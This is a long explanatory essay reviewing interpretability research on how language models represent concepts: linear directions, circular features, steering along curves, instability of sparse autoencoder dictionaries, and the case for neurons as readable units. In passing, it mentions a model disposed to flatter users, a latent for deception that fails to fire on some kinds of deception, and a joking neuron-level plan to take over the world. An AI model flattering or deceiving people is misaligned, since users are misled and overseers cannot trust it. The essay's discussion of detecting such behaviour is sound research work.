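Here a measures how strongly the inputs depend on particular combinations of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and b measures the same for the answers the network learns to give. If a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, then √(ab) = 0.2 and the cosine is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. If the answers depend on shape and colour separately, b is 0 and the cosine is 1, whatever the value of a.

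Deeper networks align better when the answers are less tangled than the inputs. Networks that start with very small weights can stay close to perfect alignment for a long time before the alignment declines to its final value, so the result depends on when training stops. When a network uses the common non-linear step that sets negative numbers to zero, clean answers no longer guarantee a cosine of 1, and the inputs matter more. Next-word prediction doesn't provide especially clean answers, since many words can follow the same text. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect partial alignment in language models.

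Yang and colleagues also proved that common non-linear steps weaken alignment, and checked this in Gemma 4, an open model from Google. When they skipped the non-linear step just before the point of measurement, alignment improved for all 18 translation concepts they tried, such as English to Spanish, but probes became only about one percentage point more accurate on average. The exact solutions cover two concepts in very simple networks, so they are better evidence about what affects linearity than about how linear a large model is.

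Whether a model stores a relation linearly also seems to depend on how often the related items appear together in its training data. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and others that tested whether a linear map can turn a model's activation for a subject into its activation for the related object. It can for countries and their capitals, which often appear together in text, but not for companies and their chief executives, which appear together less often. Earlier work had found that models learn both relations well, so a model can learn a relation without storing it linearly.

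### How many directions fit?

A large model also needs the capacity to store all its directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that people often conflate. Features are linearly represented if the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its strength. They are linearly accessible if a weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers each strength to within a small error. The first claim can be true of a network without the second, because recovering the strengths might take a more complicated procedure than a weighted sum.

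Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. If any method can be used to read them, about k × log(m/k) dimensions are enough, up to a constant factor. Garg and colleagues proved that reading them linearly requires at least about (k² / log k) × log(m/k) dimensions, and that k² × log m are enough, up to constants that depend on the permitted error.

The k² factor comes from each active feature slightly disturbing the readings of the others. To keep the total error below a given limit with k features active, each overlap must be about k times smaller than that limit. Overlaps between random directions shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of dimensions, so making them k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

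The total number of features matters much less, since it appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 13 million features to the 1.3 billion that Olah's guess about San Francisco suggests would raise k² × log m by only 28%, whereas doubling k, the number of features active at once, would quadruple it. This supports superposition as an explanation of how models could store so many features, but the theorem is about the best possible arrangement, which training may not find.

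The proof also shows that two features can be stored in quite similar directions without getting confused, as long as the probe for each feature is nearly at right angles to the vectors that store the others. Contrary to a common picture, those vectors need not be at right angles to each other.

### Circles and curves

Some concepts do not fit on a single line. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that need several dimensions and cannot be split into simpler ones. Points on a circle qualify because their two coordinates depend on each other and both are needed. Latitude and longitude together do not qualify, because they vary more or less independently and each can have its own direction. Dog breeds don't either, because a model can give each breed a direction and use one at a time.

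To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions from sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a more capable open model, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, as did the months. They also gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months.

To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers moved the activation to another day's position on it and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that other day. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and found that the day depended more on the angle than on the distance from the centre. Times between the days also had sensible positions, with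 "very late on Monday" lying towards Tuesday.

GPT-2 also has such circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days correctly. Finding a circle in a model is therefore not evidence that the model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and could not tell whether such features are rare or their search had missed them.

A linear probe can work well even when a model represents a quantity along a curve. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. A linear probe predicted this number with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six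 dimensions. Similarly, you can tell which step of a spiral staircase someone is on from their height alone, although the staircase isn't straight.

Gurnee and colleagues think the curve is a compromise. Giving every count its own direction would take 150 dimensions, while a single line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. Removing the six dimensions harmed predictions mainly where a line break came next, and replacing the activation with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

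The model also uses the curve to calculate how much room is left on the line. Some of its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between words, rotate the curve for the character count to line up with a similar curve for the line width. Each head's match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a good estimate of the number remaining. The model then places this estimate and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, where a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that don't, so the final decision is linear even though the character count is stored on a curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the study on open models and also found features that rise and fall with position instead of following a straight trend.

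### What happens when steering leaves the curve

If a model represents the seven days as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of a straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, and the activation there barely indicates any day. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what Llama 3.1 8B does at such points, using questions about days, months, letters and ages (*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*). For each task, they averaged the activations for each answer, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activation from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line.

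Along the curve, the most likely answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle the model sometimes gave more probability to unrelated words than to any one day. The researchers also searched, without using the fitted curve, for changes to the activations that would make the outputs shift naturally from one answer to the next. The resulting paths bent in the same way.

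Distance along the curve was also a better guide to how different the model's outputs would be:

| Task | Correlation using distance along the curve | Correlation using straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

*The World Inside Neural Networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, where much of this work was done, gives a more visible example. A small model predicts video frames of a car in a valley, and its activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. Moving the activations along this curve makes the car roll smoothly up and down the hill. Moving them in a straight line garbles the picture at some points and makes the car jump to another position at others.

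Both kinds of path begin and end at the same activations, so straight steering goes wrong only in between. Someone who replaced Monday with Thursday in one step would not notice the problem. But people usually steer by adding a vector with an adjustable strength, so they may well stop at a point the model never reaches by itself. It is unclear how common this problem is, because these experiments all used things with a known order or layout, and a concept such as honesty might be much closer to a straight line.

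### Curves inside flat subspaces

Defenders of the linear hypothesis can reply that all these curves lie in small linear subspaces. A circle needs only a plane, and a model can add a vector in that plane to its other features just as it adds a vector along a single direction. Olah allows for this in his version of the hypothesis, and Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this sense. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, add that a reversible linear change of coordinates turns lines into lines and planes into planes, so a linear hypothesis can consistently include planes. They regard the hypothesis as a family of claims and warn that evidence for one need not support another.

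I would put the reply's success no higher than this: it saves the claim about storage but not the usual way of steering.

 A plane can hold the weekdays without every point in it standing for a time of the week.

The reply is also informative only if the subspaces are small. Any 150 points fit in a linear subspace of 150 dimensions, and the whole activation space is a linear subspace, so with no limit on size the claim could never fail. Fitting 150 character counts into six dimensions is a real finding. The reply also leaves out at least one kind of representation. Lee and colleagues cite work on small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, that store an item's position in a sequence in concentric layers, like an onion. Making such a vector longer changes what it represents, whereas in the linear picture it should only make the same concept stronger.

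Curves partly help with building a simpler description on top of the features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, ten features cover the range of character counts, each active over its own stretch, and a single variable can replace all ten. This reduces what Gurnee and colleagues call the "complexity tax" of having so many small pieces. Goodfire describes a curve that arranges words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". A sparse autoencoder breaks it into 23 features, with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", words beginning with "morph", and human evolutionary history. Few people would guess from these labels that the features have rhyme in common.

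The curves are hard to find. Gurnee and colleagues knew which quantity to look for, and they warn that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard to apply to concepts that are not simple quantities. Goodfire is developing a method that finds curves without researchers specifying what to look for, but in *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry* it still recommends sparse autoencoders as useful within their limits.

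A variable represented along a curve can still pass the tests for a clean abstraction. For example, a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the weekdays, and an interchange intervention can swap everything in that plane, which takes the model from one valid day to another. But the high-level description must treat the day as a position on a circle. If it treats the day as a quantity that one can add to or average, it will make wrong predictions about the points between days.

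### Which object is red?

Adding features together also loses information about how they are combined, whether the features are lines or curves. Suppose a model represents "a red cube and a blue ball" as red + blue + cube + ball. It would represent "a blue cube and a red ball" in the same way. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, give the example of a duck sitting on a capybara and a capybara sitting on a duck. Language models can often tell such scenes apart, so their activations must contain more than an unordered collection of features. The paper reviews several proposals for what else they could contain.

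One is that the network transforms each object's features by a different matrix before adding them:

A(red + cube) + B(blue + ball).

"Red" now has one direction when it belongs to the first object and another when it belongs to the second. If the matrices are suitably different, later layers can read each object separately. But the same space must hold twice as many directions, and more for longer lists.

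Another proposal is to multiply the features of an object together. Suppose colours and shapes have separate spaces, where red is (1, 0) and blue is (0, 1), and cube is (1, 0) and ball is (0, 1). Multiplying every entry of the colour by every entry of the shape gives (1, 0, 0, 0) for a red cube and (0, 0, 0, 1) for a blue ball, which add up to (1, 0, 0, 1). A red ball and a blue cube add up to (0, 1, 1, 0), so the two pairs have different vectors. However, combining two vectors of 1,000 entries produces a vector of a million entries.

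A transformer can also make use of having a separate vector for each word. An attention head might copy "red" into the vector at "cube" and "blue" into the vector at "ball". Or the model might attach one arbitrary tag to "red" and "cube" and another to "blue" and "ball", then later match the words by their tags. Such a tag would not stand for anything in the text, so a researcher who examined it as a feature would find no meaning in it.

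Some evidence suggests that models spread relations across words. In BERT, an early transformer, the distances between word vectors in the middle layers reflect how far apart the words are in the sentence's grammatical structure. The evidence for the matrix proposal is more indirect. Attention heads multiply what they copy by a matrix before adding it to another word's vector, but Wattenberg and Viégas say it is still unknown whether real networks behave like their idealised version.

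If they do, dictionaries of features will contain many duplicates, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A model might have one direction for "this word is toxic" and another for "the previous word was toxic". A probe could detect toxic text well using either direction or a mixture of both, while the model's next word might depend mostly on the first. The best direction for predicting toxicity would then be a poor one for steering the model away from it. Researchers have reported such mismatches between probing and steering, though probes that pick up irrelevant correlations could also explain them.

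Grouping the features would not capture relations. "The user is deceiving the assistant" and "the assistant is deceiving the user" involve the same concepts, so a high-level description that only listed the active groups would not distinguish them. It would also need variables for who is deceiving and who is being deceived, and researchers might have to look at several words at once to find their values. However, anyone who worked out the matrices could recognise all the echoes of a concept as one feature in different roles, which would make the catalogue much shorter.

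## Is there one correct list of features?

To describe a network by groups of features, we first need a list of the features, and that list should not depend on the tool that produced it. But most lists of features in language models come from sparse autoencoders, and two autoencoders trained on the same model often produce different lists.

### Where the choices come in

An SAE turns an activation x into a long list of strengths and then rebuilds the activation from them. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, write the two steps essentially as

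f = τ(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂f + b

where f is the list of strengths, x̂ is the rebuilt activation, and τ sets most of the strengths to zero. Each column of W₂ is one direction in the dictionary. Researchers call these directions latents, to keep them apart from the features that the model itself works with. (They have no connection with Wentworth's natural latents.)

In the classic design, training adjusts W₁, W₂, b and c to make

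|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the strengths in f)

as small as possible. The first term penalises bad copies, and the second penalises using many latents or strong ones. Neither term mentions meaning. Researchers hope that the cheapest way to rebuild a model's activations is to use the model's own features.

Researchers must choose how many latents the dictionary will have and how large λ should be. Some newer designs drop λ and allow a fixed number of latents per activation, but researchers must choose that number too. Training also begins from random values, which depend on a "seed". Researchers can't determine the right setting for any of these by examining the network.

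Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied features that form a hierarchy. As a dictionary grows, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry. Splitting is fairly harmless because one can add the pieces back together. They also found a more serious problem, absorption, in which a latent fails to fire where it clearly should.

Suppose a model represents "begins with S" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" as the direction (0, 1). Most words beginning with S then produce (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1). A dictionary with the model's two directions reconstructs "short" using a strength of 1 on each, for a total of 2. A dictionary with (1, 0) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) can use the diagonal alone, at a strength of 1.41. Both reconstructions are accurate, but training penalizes total strength, so it favors the second dictionary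 even though the diagonal is not one of the model's two directions. That dictionary's latent for "begins with S" then activates on "sand" and "sister" but not on "short".

Chanin and colleagues found absorption across hundreds of SAEs trained on language models, and changing the dictionary size or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Training encourages absorption whenever one feature implies another, as "spaniel" implies "dog". A latent for deception could therefore fail to fire on the kinds of deception common enough to have their own latents, and someone who looked only at the examples on which it fires would not see these failures.

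Small dictionaries merge features and large ones split them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give reasons to doubt that any size in between gets the list right. They moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller SAE's reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Others could only replace latents it already had. The researchers then trained another SAE on the latents of an existing one and found that these were often not the smallest units. For example, a latent for Einstein split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

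A larger dictionary includes features that a smaller one missed, but it also adds compounds of features the smaller one already had. No size gives a list that is both complete and made only of basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the size to suit the task. This is sensible when the dictionary is used as a tool, but it would be odd for a list of a network's real parts to depend on the task.

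### Same model, same data, another seed

The features a dictionary contains depend on the random seed as well as the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed between training runs. With 131,000 latents trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different seeds, so the presence of the other 92,000 or so latents in each dictionary depended partly on chance.

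The classic SAE, which penalizes total activation strength, was more stable than the newer version that allows a fixed number of active latents, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features the model uses.

A latent that appears under only one seed may still pick out something real, because many dictionaries can rebuild the activations about equally well and training settles on one of them. But anyone who builds a higher-level description on a single dictionary should at least repeat the work with a second seed and keep only what appears both times. The popular account *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how, by 2024 and 2025, different teams had mapped the same AI and reported different results, and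 how a feature that people had labelled "God" might fire on any vaguely religious text, or on text with no religious connection.

### Good labels for a network that has learned nothing

Defenders of SAEs usually argue that people can label a latent by saying what the texts on which it fires have in common, which would be a strange coincidence if the latents were arbitrary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this evidence is. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights, which cannot predict text.

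To score the labels, the researchers had a language model read examples on which a latent fires and write an explanation. The model then used only that explanation to judge whether the right words were marked in a set of passages. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped, but in the smallest models there was a gap.

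As a further control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word was represented differently each time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. This suggests that the good labels come from sparse structure in the language, which even a random network leaves more or less intact. A random network still does roughly the same thing each time it processes the word "serendipitous", and most texts don't contain that word, so the network's activations have a sparse structure that an SAE can find.

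Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the label scores missed. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for something more abstract than a word. In the random models, they still fired on only one word or a few. The researchers also mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not correspond to anything rare in the input, so a random network has less structure to pass along from its input.

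SAEs may therefore still find things that a model has learned. But the result shows that we can't infer from good labels on most latents that those latents are the units the model computes with. A random control is easy enough to run that there is little excuse for leaving it out.

### A yellow shovel

Sets of latents may be more reliable than single latents. If a concept corresponds to a group of active latents, exactly which latents are in the group might not matter much. Bolik and colleagues tested this idea, which bears directly on whether larger units can be built out of features.

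They began with a simulation in which they knew the 70 true features. When two features occurred together, a large enough SAE activated roughly the union of the latents it used for each. The researchers then tested real text by giving small language models 200 sequences of phrases, such as "shovel" and then "yellow shovel", with up to five adjectives added, and comparing the latents active at the noun. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the original latents should have stayed active and some new ones should have joined them. If, hypothetically, "shovel" activated 50 latents and 20 of those went silent when "yellow" came first, the loss would be 40%. But on real text, the changes in the active latents did not match people's sense of how much the concept had changed.

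They also compared the sets with old psychological data on typicality. People say that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. If the latents divide concepts as people do, those for "bird" should overlap more with those for "robin" than with those for "penguin". The correlation between overlap and typicality was around zero for most categories. The best SAE result at sorting words into categories was also below the best result from the model's ordinary word vectors.

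Some of this instability is not a failure of the SAE. A model may represent a shovel differently when the shovel is described as yellow, in which case the latents reflect a real change. SAEs with a fixed number of active latents could not pass the test even in principle, because each newly active latent replaces another. The main results also come from a model with 270 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Still, a researcher who wants to define "shovel" as a set of latents needs that set to stay the same when the shovel's color changes, whatever the cause of the instability.

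### Must there be a list at all?

In *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned the aim of listing every feature. There is plenty of evidence for the weak hypothesis, that a network represents many things as directions. The strong hypothesis is that it represents everything this way, so a complete list of features and the connections between them would be a complete account of the network. Smith thinks that people move from the weak hypothesis to the strong one without noticing how much more they are assuming.

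One of his reasons comes from an example by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A programmer says of a rival's chess program that it thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark is true, and an opponent can use it to win, but no line of the program contains such a rule. The habit results from many other rules working together. A language model could likewise be disposed to flatter its users without having a feature for flattery. A correct list of its features would then omit the disposition people wanted to know about.

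This counts against the strong hypothesis, and its implications for high-level abstraction are mixed. "Brings its queen out early" is a high-level description that predicts how the chess program plays, but it isn't a clean abstraction because nobody can point to the place in the program that holds it and change it there. If much of what matters in language models is like that, people may have to settle for descriptions that predict behaviour but don't identify a mechanism they can change.

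Another response to the unstable dictionaries is holism, the view that a sign has its meaning only as part of a whole system of signs. For example, once another latent has absorbed "short", an accurate label for the "begins with S" latent would be "begins with S, except for the words this dictionary handles separately", and one can't write that label without knowing the rest of the dictionary. On this view, two dictionaries can both be good descriptions if one reads each as a whole, and asking which is correct is like asking whether Russian is correct to have separate basic words for light and dark blue.

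Holism makes the disagreement between seeds less alarming, but it would also prevent researchers from labeling a single latent "deception" and monitoring it without the rest of its dictionary, which is one of the main things they hoped to do. If both dictionaries describe the same network, it should also be possible to translate claims about the network from one into the other. Finding the same high-level variable in both, with the same effects under intervention, would be good evidence that it is part of the network and not an artifact of the dictionary.

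### Back to the neurons

Neurons do not have this problem, because they are part of the network and everyone who downloads the same model gets the same ones. Researchers turned to SAEs only because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at Goodfire, was one of the people behind that decision. In October 2026, he called it a mistake in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the famous evidence for such neurons was misread, in part by him.

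The best-known tangled neuron is in the vision network InceptionV1 and fires for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen its pictures hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what they had in common and found a V shape. IBTimes UK's article about the essay reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell don't.

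The pool tables and the dobermann make the V shape convincing. The description "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a pool table, and "animal faces and vehicles" would wrongly include the dobermann. The cats and cars alone would prove little, because it is easy to find something in common between any two pictures.

Cammarata also withdraws the *Zoom In* example of a car feature spread over dog neurons. He and Olah found that circuit in 2019 and interpreted it as the network storing "car" where later neurons could recover it. He now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

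Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. When researchers first studied the network, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with the ordinary design improvements that later networks use, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. If networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of space, these neurons should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. This is evidence against superposition of neurons in this family of vision networks, but it is weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more unrelated facts.

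Cammarata explains the remaining mixing differently, through what he calls recursive generalization. In his account, a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and then extends to related things. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the essay in *I Can See Everything*, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some scrambled web addresses and some Bengali. Cammarata thought this mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

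The "iy" neuron shows how loosely the inputs that activate a neuron can be related. Its history explains why it fires on "do it yourself", but someone told only that it detects "iy" would not have predicted this. A higher-level description needs parts that support such predictions. Neurons like this one are less arbitrary than superposition would make them, but they may be no easier to use without a list of the related inputs they also fire on.

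### From 1.7% to 90%

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. A neuron in this model can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and he counts these two "poles" separately. Roughly 90% of the poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain about 2–4%. He says the results are similar in models with trillions of parameters.

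News reports compare these figures with one from 2023, when a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL as interpretable. He later re-examined the model with newer AI tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning.

| Figure | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL, all 307,200 neurons | Neurons for which a short explanation by GPT-4 captured more than half the variance in firing |
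| About 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL, sample of 500 | Neurons with one main meaning |
| About 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job |

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes the 2023 test and gives the count as 5,203 neurons. The test was demanding because an explanation had to predict how strongly a neuron would fire, so one that correctly named the neuron's main role could still fail by getting the strengths wrong. The 2026 figures use an easier standard, which is whether the neuron has a main role that can be named. GPT-2 XL has not changed since 2019, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% comes from better tools and a different standard, not from cleaner networks. Nobody can work out how much each contributed until someone scores the new explanations by the old method. With 500 neurons, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, far smaller than the effect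 of the definition.

Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one considers and on what one counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether all of these count as one thing is a matter of judgement. He included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the definition is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, several of the essay's examples still look to him like neurons with more than one meaning, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". His objection has some merit, because Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, on the grounds that they are similar from the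 network's point of view. Without an independent way to establish that similarity, no neuron could be evidence against Cammarata's view.

### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide firmer tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote. They study a newer Qwen model that uses only some of its neurons for each word. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations every time the model ran, its prediction error rose by 2.9%. The model therefore predicts almost as well with only the strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe. This partly justifies Cammarata in paying less attention to the weak ones.

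The paper also looks at what a neuron does instead of what it means. The researchers traced which earlier parts of the network drive a neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the occasions on which it fires by these connections. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron's main role involved Colorado, but it had a rare second role involving tornadoes. Grouping by connections is a better criterion than whether a collection of texts seems to have a theme, because it depends on the network's own wiring. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

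They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, since passages about Colorado, for example, are much easier to tell from random text than from passages about Utah. A harder test was to remove a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also use a description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion words and word pieces. This is impressive because a description that only summarised known examples would give little help in going beyond them.

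All these results depend on which texts the researchers used, as testingthewaters (2026) objected in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong reply to Goodfire. testingthewaters wants the same tests run on gibberish, on prompts designed to break a model's safety training, and on made-up patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. People want interpretability largely for new situations, and a neuron that is easy to interpret on ordinary web pages might behave differently in those.

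Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came to a similar view of neurons by looking at their outputs. Whenever a neuron fires, it adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled up or down. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". Without looking at that output, the two inputs seem arbitrarily mixed, and an automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

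In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so a single list could serve for much of the network. Someone still has to decide which concepts count as unrelated, but looking at outputs leaves less room for inventive explanations of what a set of texts might share.

### A fixed list of parts

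If these results hold up, neurons give interpretability a list that is the same for every researcher, which SAEs could not. But each neuron is only a small part of the model. GPT-2 XL, an early and modest model, has 307,200 neurons, and the largest current models have millions. Many of the concepts that people care about will not have their own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although those neurons tend to represent concepts related to the fact. Even if neurons are readable, the residual stream may still have superposition, because thousands of neurons write to it and their vectors can overlap.

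Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that neurons that are harmless alone might be dangerous in combination. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. With 307,200 neurons, there are about 47 billion possible pairs to check. Cammarata hopes that each neuron people understand will narrow down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword, so that the work gets easier. He does not expect to find one neuron for deception. He thinks it more likely that several smaller mechanisms contribute to deceptive behaviour, and that researchers will have to identify them before they can say what counts as deception.

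## Do features group into larger parts?

Even if every neuron or feature had a clear meaning, there would still be far too many to think about. Researchers have therefore looked for groups that people could treat as single parts. Groups are easy to produce, since a clustering program will divide any collection and people can usually find a theme in the result. To help predict what a network does, a group needs a boundary that comes from the network, not the researcher. Changing the group should also have the effect its label suggests, and the same group should work on other inputs.

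### Families and branches in vision models

The hope that features group into larger parts began with InceptionV1, an image classifier with neurons that detect curves at different angles. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) showed that the network has many such families of neurons, each detecting variations of the same feature. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Colour detectors respond to different hues, and dog-snout detectors come in left-facing and right-facing pairs.

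The connections between families are orderly too. A curve detector excites the detector for the same angle in the next layer and inhibits the one for the opposite angle. If we rotate both detectors by the same amount, the connection between them stays roughly the same, except that its spatial layout rotates as well:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)),

where W is the connection from one neuron to another and T replaces a neuron with its rotated counterpart. If ten curve detectors feed ten others and this rule holds exactly, the 100 connections between them reduce to ten, one for each angle between two detectors.

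The symmetry is only approximate, and the researchers picked unusually tidy detectors to illustrate it. Some families are also missing members. But nobody designed the network to have these families, and at least some of them appeared in every model trained on natural images that the team studied.

Olah later suggested that language models have families as well, citing neurons that respond to a particular word in a particular language. If a model had a feature for each of 1,000 words in each of 20 languages, two variables, word and language, would describe all 20,000 features. This would be a weaker simplification than the curve family offers, because rotating one curve detector gives the others, while no such rule turns one word into another.

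Related features can also be concentrated in one part of a network. Most of InceptionV1's layers have four branches, which are sets of neurons that cannot exchange information until the branches rejoin. *Branch Specialization* reports that in one layer, all 30 curve-related features are in a single branch, which has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. The probability of this by chance is less than 1 in 10²⁰.

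Neurons in that branch take input from larger patches of the image than their neighbours do, which might be why the curves are there. The researchers reply that the matching branch one layer earlier has the same patch size but specialises in colour. They also looked at InceptionV1's first two layers, which have no branches. The connections between these neurons divided mainly between colour and black-and-white, and then between fine and coarse detail. This suggested that a layer with four branches would divide along both lines, and when they trained a network with such a layer, it seemed to.

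The pattern is much less clear in later layers. In the later layers of AlexNet, an older vision network, the researchers saw dozens of small clusters but could not be confident they weren't noise. Olah thought superposition was the likely cause. If so, the pattern should return once an SAE has separated the features. Bozoukov did find examples in InceptionV1's later layers (*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, 2025). However, similar features tended to be in branches with the same patch size from one layer to the next, which again makes patch size a more plausible explanation.

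Researchers can also look for parts in a network without branches, by finding groups of neurons that connect strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. The economist Herbert Simon called this property near-decomposability. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) found that trained networks usually divide into such groups more cleanly than networks with random weights, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights in shuffled positions.

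Filan and his co-workers then tested whether the groups mattered by disabling each one and comparing the damage with that from disabling the same number of random neurons in the same layers. They also generated images that strongly activated a whole group, to see whether its neurons responded to similar things. Only some of the groups were important and coherent. The experiments mostly used image classifiers, so they are better evidence that neural networks can have parts than that large language models have them.

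### Maps of concepts

In language models, the directions of features are the easiest thing to examine. *The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li and others, found that SAE latents for related concepts cluster together. The SAE may cause some of this clustering, since a larger dictionary often splits one latent into several that are likely to be close together.

Park et al. proposed a more specific pattern for categories such as animals, in which the step from a category's vector to a subcategory's vector is at right angles to the category's vector. For example, if the vector for "animal" is (1, 0) and the vector for "bird" is (1, 1), the step between them is (0, 1). Adding this step specifies the kind of animal without changing how strongly the vector represents "animal". But right angles are weak evidence of a hierarchy in a space with so many dimensions, and critics found the same pattern where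 there was no hierarchy.

One can also group features by their labels. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, had a language model write a short description of each of 36,864 latents from the small model SmolLM2. They then placed latents with similar descriptions close together on a map, and an analyst named the regions, such as "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". The map is convenient for browsing, but two latents can be neighbours on it even if the model never uses them together. Since latents from a network with random weights can also get good descriptions, a similar map of such a network might look just as sensible.

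### Latents that fire together

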